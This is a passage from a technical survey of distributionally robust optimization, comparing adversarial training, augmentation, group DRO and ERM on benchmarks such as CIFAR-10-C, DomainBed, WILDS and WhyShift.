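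A related result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for every classifier. If the error rate under noise is μ, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For most noisy images at σ = 0.1 to be more than 0.5 from any error, the error rate under that noise must be below about three in ten million. Ford and colleagues conclude that research on adversarial robustness and corruptions should be pursued together, and they recommend testing adversarial defences on benchmarks such as ImageNet-C.

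The argument depends on the noise being random in every direction, but fog changes neighbouring pixels together. The geometry does not prevent that change from pointing towards the decision boundary.

### Adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C

Earlier studies disagreed about whether adversarial training helps with common corruptions. Kireev and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the training radius. Most previous work had tested published networks, which were trained at radii suited to adversarial attacks.

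Kireev and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks at many radii. When the radius limited the change to each pixel value, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was about 74.5% for ordinary training, 82.7% for adversarial training at 1/255 and 73.8% at the standard 8/255. The 8/255 radius, which gives the most protection against attack, was slightly worse on corrupted images than ordinary training.

The next table gives their results for a limit on Euclidean distance, as the percentage of images classified correctly. The column for ε = 0 is for ordinary training.

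| Corruption | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 84.5 | 87.1 | 83.7 | 78.6 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
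| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Average accuracy on corrupted images peaks at ε = 0.1, although the corruptions are between 4 and 130 times that size. Accuracy on every corruption in the table is lower at ε = 1 than at ε = 0.5, whereas a larger radius should help if the accuracy came from having the corruptions inside the neighbourhood. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Once a larger radius lowers accuracy on clean images too much, it also lowers accuracy on corrupted ones.

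The size of a corruption doesn't predict whether accuracy improves, either. Frost moves images further than fog does, but at ε = 0.1 accuracy on frost rose from 80.6% to 86.9%, while accuracy on fog fell by 11 points. The largest gains were on noise and glass blur, where the ordinary network had the most room to improve.

Kireev and colleagues picked the best radius using the test corruptions, which could inflate the results, but they got the same Euclidean radius when they repeated the choice on four extra corruption types. A larger network, WideResNet-28-10, improved by a similar amount, from 75.6% to 85.5%. However, most of the encouraging evidence comes from very small images. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes at full resolution, the best adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

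### Why fog and contrast get worse

One explanation distinguishes high spatial frequencies, which are fine detail such as grain and sharp edges, from low ones, which are broad patterns of light and dark. According to *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), training on Gaussian noise or adversarial examples makes networks rely less on high frequencies. This helps with noise, which disturbs fine detail, and with blur, which removes it. Fog and low contrast mainly affect low frequencies, which the network still needs.

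That explanation is incomplete, because training on low-frequency disturbances can fail to protect against fog. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) added random noise with the same frequency content as the benchmark's fog to training images. The network became more robust to low-frequency disturbances but less accurate on fog. Its accuracy fell from 90.9% at the mildest fog to 46.3% at the thickest.

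Yin and colleagues suggest that most of the information in natural images is in the low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not broad patterns. The experiment also shows that a training disturbance can match a corruption in one respect, here its spectrum, without preparing a network for that corruption.

There may be a simpler reason for the contrast results, though none of these experiments isolates it. Lowering the contrast shrinks every difference between images, including the differences between classes. A network that has learned to ignore small differences could then ignore those that distinguish the classes.

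Changing the frequencies a network uses can change which corruptions it handles poorly. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), a network trained to favour low frequencies was the most robust to blur on ImageNet-C, while one that used a broad range of frequencies gained more on weather and digital corruptions. An average over 15 corruption types can hide these differences, so the network with the better CIFAR-10-C score might be the worse choice for a driving system on a foggy coast.

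### Augmentation with and without worst-case training

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its images. It usually chooses the alterations at random, whereas adversarial training searches for the most damaging one. Kireev and colleagues trained networks with neither method, with each alone and with both, which is the comparison needed to tell which method accounts for a gain.

Their augmentation methods include AugMix, which combines several image alterations. An optional consistency term penalises the network for giving different predictions on altered versions of the same image. Their own worst-case method, RLAT, perturbs the features in several layers of the network as well as the pixels. The table gives percentage accuracy on corrupted images.

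| Training | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean limit | 83.4 | 48.4 |
| RLAT | 84.1 | 48.8 |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 85.0 | 55.2 |
| AugMix | 86.6 | 52.3 |
| AugMix and RLAT | 88.5 | 54.8 |
| AugMix with consistency term | 88.6 | 59.3 |
| AugMix with consistency term and RLAT | 89.6 | 61.1 |

On CIFAR-10-C, RLAT adds 9.5 points of accuracy to ordinary training but only 1.0 to the strongest form of AugMix, so augmentation alone can correct most of the errors that RLAT corrects. Ordinary adversarial training adds 0.4 points to the strongest AugMix. Accuracy varied by about 0.2 points across three runs of RLAT alone, so the 1.0-point gain is probably real, but the 0.4-point gain is less certain.

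On ImageNet-100, by contrast, RLAT adds 1.3 points alone and 1.8 on top of the strongest AugMix, so the gains from the two methods barely overlap. But augmentation contributes 11.8 points, and adding RLAT to it lowers clean accuracy from 88.4% to 87.1%.

The row for Gaussian noise needs care because noise is also one of the test corruptions, but it does show a difference between average and worst-case training. When Kireev and colleagues added noise of one strength to every training image, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was only 80.5%. The network's loss was lowest at almost exactly the noise strength used in training, and higher with less noise. In high dimensions, noise of a fixed strength nearly always has about the same length, so the network had hardly seen smaller changes. Leaving half the images clean raised accuracy to 85.0%. Adversarial training didn't have this problem, perhaps because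 its changes are much smaller.

Augmentation's lead may depend on how closely the augmentations resemble the test corruptions. Kireev and colleagues note, as earlier work did, that one AugMix operation, which reduces the number of colour levels, looks rather like JPEG compression. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, studied this systematically by measuring the similarity between augmentations and test corruptions in a feature space. Similarity correlated strongly with performance. When they chose new corruptions that looked unlike those in ImageNet-C, recent augmentation methods did significantly worse.

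This result weakens the argument for augmentation as general protection, but it doesn't restore the argument for worst-case training, which has failed on fog and contrast. Adversarial training does have one advantage here, because it improved results on 12 of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C even though Kireev and colleagues gave it no altered images that could resemble the test, apart from random flips and crops.

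The two methods overlap somewhat. *Principled learning method for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization with local perturbations* (2020) treats augmentations that stay close to the original data as a case for Wasserstein DRO, with a neighbourhood that contains the altered data. A strong blur or a mixture of two photographs is much further from the original data, and small-radius theory gives no bound for it.

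### DRO-Augment

*DRO-Augment Framework* (June 2025), by Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis, combined augmentation directly with Wasserstein DRO and reported that the combination outperformed existing augmentation methods under severe corruption and adversarial attack. The revised version, by Hu, Jin and colleagues, makes the narrower claim that adding DRO improves calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy, while largely preserving accuracy on corrupted images.

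The method first augments each batch of images, then minimises

average loss + ε · (size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input)

The second term penalises a network whose loss changes quickly when the image changes. It approximates the worst loss over a small Wasserstein neighbourhood without searching for damaging inputs.

Hu and colleagues tried three kinds of augmentation. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, Manifold Mixup blends features inside the network, and NoisyMix adds noise and a stability penalty to feature blending. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy in per cent. Without augmentation or DRO, the network scored 75.45% on CIFAR-10-C and 49.40% on CIFAR-100-C.

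| Augmentation | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C with DRO | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C with DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 79.25 | 80.75 | 53.29 | 54.24 |
| Manifold Mixup | 78.71 | 77.99 | 53.31 | 54.35 |
| NoisyMix | 91.47 | 91.72 | 71.60 | 71.46 |

NoisyMix alone raises accuracy by 16 points on CIFAR-10-C and 22 on CIFAR-100-C, though its noise overlaps with the noise in these benchmarks. DRO changes accuracy by at most 1.5 points in either direction.

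Even the 1.5-point gain for Mixup may overstate the effect. Hu and colleagues tried six values of ε, and the table shows the one with the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. The other five gave gains of 0.3 to 0.8 points. All the runs used a single random seed. When they retrained some of the configurations on different hardware, accuracy on corrupted images changed by up to 0.6 points, which is as large as several of the gains.

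The effect on calibration is much clearer. With NoisyMix, adding DRO cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 20.76% to 7.77%. On CIFAR-100-C, the gap was 21.88% without DRO and 12.95% with it. A hospital that passes uncertain cases to a doctor would benefit from better calibration even if the number of errors stayed the same. Kireev and colleagues also found that adversarial training reduced the gap on corrupted CIFAR images from 16.6% to 10.5%.

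Hu and colleagues didn't test DRO without augmentation, so their experiments can't show how much the benefits of the two overlap. Kireev and colleagues did test a similar gradient penalty alone, and it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 74.6% to about 78%. This kind of penalty, like adversarial training, seems to help an otherwise unprotected network more than a well-augmented one.

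The theory behind DRO-Augment doesn't bound the loss on these benchmarks. Its approximation to Wasserstein DRO assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which is about 0.0045 for 50,000 images. Hu and colleagues used values between 0.0001 and 0.005. A radius that small allows for sampling error, but Gaussian noise moves an image by 2 or more. Their generalisation theorem bounds the worst loss near the distribution of mixed training images. It also requires the best prediction function to have a smoothness order greater than half the number of input values, which means above 1,536 for a CIFAR image.

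### Larger and more varied training data

The controlled comparisons above use small networks trained from scratch, so they don't measure what worst-case training would add to a large pretrained model. Such models can also gain robustness from their training data. Kireev and colleagues, citing the original work on CLIP, report that pretraining on a very large set of captioned images can substantially improve robustness, including to common corruptions. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) attributes CLIP's robustness mainly to the diversity of its training data, citing a 2022 analysis by Fang and colleagues. Training on diverse data doesn't involve a search for worst cases and gives no certificate.

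Training vision models on web-scale data also makes the older benchmarks harder to interpret. Web images are likely to include many foggy, blurred and heavily compressed photographs, so ImageNet-C may no longer test these models on anything new. *LAION-C* (2025) is an out-of-distribution benchmark for such models. To isolate the effect of worst-case training in them, an experiment would have to keep the pretraining data and augmentation fixed, change only the worst-case term, and use corruptions that are rare in the training data.

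## Experiments on new domains and populations

A model may have to work on a new style of image, at another hospital or in another country. The certificates guarantee little for shifts this large, but DRO could still produce better models than ERM, and researchers can test that directly. Many of their experiments use group DRO, which doesn't measure distance between distributions.

### Group DRO

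In group DRO, the developer names groups in the training data, such as patients over 70 or images from one camera. The neighbourhood contains every mixture of those groups, in any proportions. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and a mixture made up entirely of the worst group reaches that limit. Therefore

worst loss over the neighbourhood = highest loss on any group

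During training, the method gives more weight to whichever groups have the highest losses.

Suppose 95% of the cows in a training set stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A classifier that uses only the background is 95% accurate on average but misclassifies every cow on sand. Another classifier uses the animal and is 90% accurate in all four combinations of animal and background. ERM selects the first classifier, while group DRO selects the second if the developer has named the four combinations as groups. If the training set contained no cows on sand, group DRO's objective would not favour the second.

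Sagawa and colleagues adapted group DRO to large neural networks in 2019, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. A large network can fit every training example, so the training loss is close to zero on every group and reweighting the groups changes little. To prevent this, they put a stronger penalty on large network weights or stopped training early. With either change, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

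In those tasks, the difficult groups were present in the training data, and the developers knew which examples belonged to them. Later methods infer the groups instead, and many then apply group DRO. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) argues that these methods still assume each group's training data represents the group well. If a hospital has only 20 patients with a rare condition, the next 20 may look quite different. The paper therefore lets the distribution within each group vary, as well as the groups' proportions.

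*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also allows for uncertainty within groups, and tests its method on the Adult dataset, which records the incomes of 47,621 people. The training sample had equal numbers of people at every education level, while the test sample kept the original proportions. ERM's accuracy was 55% on average and 8% on the worst group. Standard DRO also did very poorly. The paper's method beat both, as well as group DRO.

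The ERM result looks suspiciously low, because a model that predicted an income of $50,000 or less for everyone in the Adult data would be right about 76% of the time. Averaging over groups instead of people might explain part of the difference, but a large gain over such a weak baseline is limited evidence for a robust method.

### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of domain generalisation methods but had tested them with different datasets, networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares nine methods under the same conditions. They include ERM and group DRO with each training domain as a group. The paper's testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets. Two contain rotated or coloured handwritten digits, and the other five include PACS, VLCS and DomainNet.

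For each dataset, they held out each domain in turn, trained on the others, and tested on the one held out. They tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) for every method. They ran the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in all.

A developer then has to pick one of the 20 models without any data from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to do this, and they compare three ways:

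- **Training-domain validation** picks the model that does best on held-out images from the training domains. It assumes that the new domain resembles them.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** omits each training domain in turn and picks the hyperparameters that do best on the omitted ones. It assumes that all domains are random draws from a common source.
- **Oracle selection** picks the model that does best on labelled images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid benchmark, but it indicates how much better selection might achieve.

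The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the seven datasets.

| Model selection | ERM | Group DRO | Best of the nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 61.8 | 64.7 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

No method beat ERM by as much as one point. Group DRO's deficit came mainly from DomainNet, where its accuracy with training-domain validation was 33.7%, compared with 41.2% for ERM. On the other six datasets, it trailed ERM by 0.4 points on average, but led by 0.6 with oracle selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't explain the DomainNet result. DomainNet includes very crude drawings as well as photographs, and Group DRO may have trained too much on the drawings because it favours the hardest domain.

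There was little reason to expect group DRO to do well on a new domain. If the training domains are photographs, paintings and cartoons, its neighbourhood consists of all mixtures of the three, so it does not cover sketches.

Model selection mattered most on the coloured digits, where the link between colour and label changes from one domain to the next. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a model to use features that predict the label in the same way in every training domain. With oracle selection, it reached 70.2% accuracy, against 58.5% for ERM. With training-domain validation, both reached about 52%. IRM could produce a much better model, but a developer would have needed labelled images from the test domain to identify it, and the same problem arises when choosing a DRO radius.

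ERM also beat the best results Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in earlier papers, with 85.7% on PACS compared with 84.5%. They suspect the gain came from a larger network, more data augmentation and careful tuning, and note that some rival methods might also improve with the same techniques.

Newer methods have a small reported lead over ERM. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives PACS averages of 83.8% for ERM and 87.3% for GMoE, a network with several specialised parts. On sketches, GMoE scored 76.7% and ERM 77.1%, so GMoE's lead comes from the other three styles. The two studies' figures for ERM differ by 1.9 points, more than half of GMoE's lead.

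### WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubt that some of these datasets are realistic, since a developer who needs to classify cartoons could label a few cartoons. They suggest medical images from different hospitals as a better test. In one task from WILDS, a benchmark that Koh and colleagues published in 2021, a model trained on tissue slides from some hospitals has to detect tumours in slides from another. The benchmark's ten datasets also cover satellite images and the wildlife photographs that Aolaritei and colleagues used.

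Koh and colleagues found that models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse on shifted data than on the original distribution for every WILDS dataset. The gap remained when they used existing methods for handling shifts, including group DRO. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) similarly summarises WILDS as showing that gaps persist even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks. It also cites NICO++, a benchmark of 200,000 images, for the finding that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

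### Accuracy before and after a shift

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones. The synthetic shifts included corruptions and adversarial attacks, and the natural ones used newly collected photographs. Robustness to the synthetic shifts often transferred little or not at all. The gains from adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C are therefore weak evidence that the same training would help at another hospital.

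A more accurate model usually does better on new data as well, so Taori and colleagues measured how far each model exceeded the accuracy expected from its score on the original test set. Most robust training methods gave no such advantage on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, which helped in several cases but left much of the accuracy gap. Namkoong, who has helped develop DRO, draws the same conclusion for ImageNet in the talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* and adds that the cost of collecting data limits this approach.

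In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues compared models' expected accuracy before and after a shift. Across many kinds of model, the two accuracies had a nearly linear relation once both were rescaled. The relation held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and for the satellite and wildlife images in WILDS. It was weaker for some CIFAR-10-C corruptions and for the tissue slides in WILDS.

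A simple case shows how such a line can arise. Suppose 80% of the new cases are like the old ones and 20% are hard cases that every model gets right half the time. A model that was 80% accurate falls to 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50, or 74%, and one that was 90% accurate falls to 82%. If new accuracy is plotted against old accuracy, every other model lies on the same straight line.

A certificate for all shifts of up to 0.2 in total variation covers this shift, but it guarantees accuracies of only 60% for the first model and 70% for the second, because a shift of that size can replace a fifth of the cases with ones the model gets wrong. These bounds would also hold if the first model rose to 95% and the second fell to 70%. A lower bound on each model's accuracy therefore doesn't predict which model will do better, or by how much.

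The adversary can also choose a different worst distribution for each model, whereas a benchmark tests every model on the same images. The linear relation appears because the same images tend to be difficult for different models. A certificate for one model uses no information about the others, and a linear relation across existing models gives no guarantee for a shift that nobody has tested.

Distance is not a reliable substitute for this relation, as Mehra and colleagues' results on PACS showed.

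### Pretraining and domains the model has already seen

Pretrained models have made the older domain benchmarks look easy. CLIP's high accuracy on PACS could mean that it generalises well to new styles, or that its training data already contained many paintings, cartoons and sketches.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) questions whether the standard benchmarks test domain generalisation in large pretrained models such as CLIP. It compares the domains within each benchmark, using a network that estimates how unfamiliar an image is, and finds that the domains are not well separated. The paper concludes that current tests are too easy for large models, possibly because the pretraining data included similar images. As a harder test, it fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and evaluates it on a wider range of datasets, with larger visual shifts and different class labels.

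High accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because it would follow from either. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Brendel and colleagues tested the explanations by removing pretraining images that closely resembled the test images and training CLIP again. Accuracy fell on some benchmarks but stayed high overall, so near-copies of the test images can't account for most of CLIP's success.

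In their later paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, they removed whole styles from the training data instead. They built one training set of only natural images and another of only renditions, such as drawings and paintings. Models did much worse when tested on the type of image they hadn't been trained on, and they attribute a significant part of CLIP's performance to training examples from the test domains.

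The two results are compatible. CLIP can recognise a sketch that is unlike any particular sketch in its training data, but it apparently needs to have seen many sketches. This is encouraging for a developer who wants a model for sketches, but it is weaker evidence about how the model would handle images from a new type of scanner, which are likely to be rare on the web.

### When the relation between input and label changes

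People usually label photographs by looking at them, so a picture of a horse keeps its label in a new collection. But the columns in tabular data, such as census records, often leave out something that affects the label. For example, two people with the same age, education and occupation may have very different incomes if one lives in California and the other in Puerto Rico.

Jiashuo Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how often this happens. (This is a different Liu from the one behind the Wasserstein-KL guarantee.) Their testbed, WhyShift, uses five datasets from the US census and traffic records. They trained 22 kinds of method in more than 86,000 configurations and tested them mostly on data from other places or later years.

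To separate changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between input and label, they used a procedure from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. It compares the old and new populations on a shared distribution S, which favours inputs that are common in both:

S(x) is proportional to P(x)·Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

Suppose a clinic's patients go from 80% young and 20% old to the reverse. S then weights the two groups equally. A model's error rate was 5% for young patients and 15% for old ones, and the rate for old patients has since risen to 25%. The procedure divides the total increase in error into three steps.

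| Patients | Error rates used | Average error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old population | old | 7% | |
| Shared distribution | old | 10% | 3 points, from inputs |
| Shared distribution | new | 15% | 5 points, from the relation |
| New population | new | 21% | 6 points, from inputs |

With real data, a classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones provides the weights for estimating the averages over S. The division depends partly on the choice of S. If the middle step used the clinic's old population instead of S, the relation would account for only 2 points; if it used the new population, 8.

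The WhyShift analysis covered 169 pairs of source and target where accuracy fell by more than eight points. In 87.2% of them, the change in the relation accounted for more than half of the fall, although the paper's introduction gives the share as 80%. The next table shows seven examples. Its last column, R², measures how closely source and target accuracy follow a straight line across all the models, with 1 for a perfect fit.

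| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to the relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
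| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The linear relation that Miller and colleagues found is much weaker when the relation between input and label changes. The contrast with shifts mainly in the inputs is clear in these examples, but only the last two rows show such shifts. Jiashuo Liu and colleagues created one of the two artificially by resampling Californians by age.

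Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt (2023), by contrast, found a linear trend between accuracy before and after a shift. Their benchmark, presented in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with its own shift. The loss of accuracy was closely related to changes in how common each label was. Whether the linear trend holds for tabular data therefore seems to depend on which shifts a benchmark includes.

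These findings matter because most of the guarantees cover only limited changes in the relation. A developer who compared only the inputs from New York and Bogotá would not measure the cause of the errors.

Adding missing variables to a dataset can remove some of these shifts. Namkoong describes an employment model trained in California without data on the languages people speak. Its accuracy fell in Puerto Rico, where language affects employment differently, and improved when language was added as an input. The relation between the inputs and employment differed between the two places only when language was left out, and changing the neighbourhood's radius would not supply that information.

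### DRO on tabular data

The WhyShift team later expanded the study into a benchmark of DRO methods, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Tianyu Wang, Liu and colleagues; first posted in 2023, last revised in 2025). Li and colleagues cite it as a 2026 article in *Management Science*. The benchmark covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Wang and colleagues find that robust methods perform no better than ordinary ones on these shifts.

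The benchmark also examines which design choices affect a DRO model's accuracy. Namkoong describes an analysis of about 10,000 DRO models that varied in four respects:

- the kind of model, such as a linear model, a neural network or an ensemble of decision trees;
- the distance and radius that define the neighbourhood;
- how much of the shift came from the relation between input and label;
- whether developers chose hyperparameters by average or worst-case results.

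The model class had by far the largest effect, and tree ensembles performed best. The neighbourhood's effect was inconsistent and could change from one prediction task to another. Tianyu Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that the model class and how developers pick hyperparameters matter more than the neighbourhood or its radius.

Comparing a published DRO method with ERM can be misleading if the two use different types of model. If DRO is used with a linear model and ERM with a tree ensemble, the result mostly reflects the difference between the models, and swapping them would make DRO look better than it is.

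*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) avoids the problem by using the same neural network throughout. Its DRO variant, ALSO, did best on most of 14 tabular datasets, ahead of ordinary training and several other DRO methods. The researchers chose datasets with features that suit DRO, such as rare classes, extreme values or a large shift between training and test data. DRO may well help in such cases, but the comparison doesn't show whether ALSO would beat a well-tuned tree ensemble.

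Large pretrained models for tables have not removed the gap between groups either. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives average and worst-group scores on five datasets. The pretrained model TabICL averaged 73.6 but scored 47.5 on its worst group, a gap of about 26 points. XGBoost, a tree ensemble, was slightly behind with 72.9 and 46.0, as was an ordinary neural network trained with ERM, with 72.1 and 44.7.

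The ranking also changes between datasets. On bank marketing data, the ordinary network's worst-group score was 42.0, higher than TabICL's 40.4 and XGBoost's 33.9. TabICL's pretraining data were synthetic tables, so prior exposure to these datasets probably does not explain its results.

### The case for DRO

DomainBed averages accuracy over a few domains, and a method could protect against rare disasters without improving that average. If 5% of the possible domains would cause a disaster, three randomly chosen test domains would include none of them 86% of the time. With 50 test domains, the chance of including none falls to 8%.

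US states offer a test of roughly that size. Namkoong reports that DRO was unreliable even when he judged it by accuracy in the worst state. On the public health insurance task, DRO with a KL neighbourhood did improve the worst result. When his team trained tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution this method found, accuracy in the worst of 50 states rose again, but accuracy across the states dropped a lot. A government that had to meet a minimum standard in every state might accept that trade, but a company that cares about total errors would not.

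The choice of neighbourhood may explain some of the disappointing results. Namkoong found that the worst-case distributions didn't resemble the real targets, and he criticises researchers for choosing neighbourhoods for mathematical convenience. In another experiment, his team let only some variables shift, starting with those that differed most between age groups. For the shift from Nebraska to Louisiana, they instead let the relation between income and insurance coverage change, since it had changed the most. Accuracy varied widely with the choice of variables, so a neighbourhood based on knowledge of the shift can behave very differently from a generic one.

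Li and colleagues' theory gives a related reason to expect mixed results. When the real shift is the worst one in the neighbourhood, their bound for DRO is better than their bound for robust satisficing, unless the radius is much too small. The further the real shift is from that worst case, the more performance DRO loses to unnecessary protection.

In *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026) recommend DRO for businesses that can't obtain data from the population they will serve, and use predicting customer departures as an example. Their argument is strongest when a business knows what kind of change to expect. Namkoong similarly sees DRO as useful when a few terms can describe the real shift, as with fairness across demographic groups. In an earlier study of an auto-complete service, he and his colleagues found that DRO kept performance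 more even over time and helped the service keep its minority users.

The experiments with selected variables used data from the target populations to decide what could shift. A developer who can collect a little of that data may not need DRO, since Jiashuo Liu and colleagues found that even a small labelled validation set from the target population helped greatly in choosing a model.
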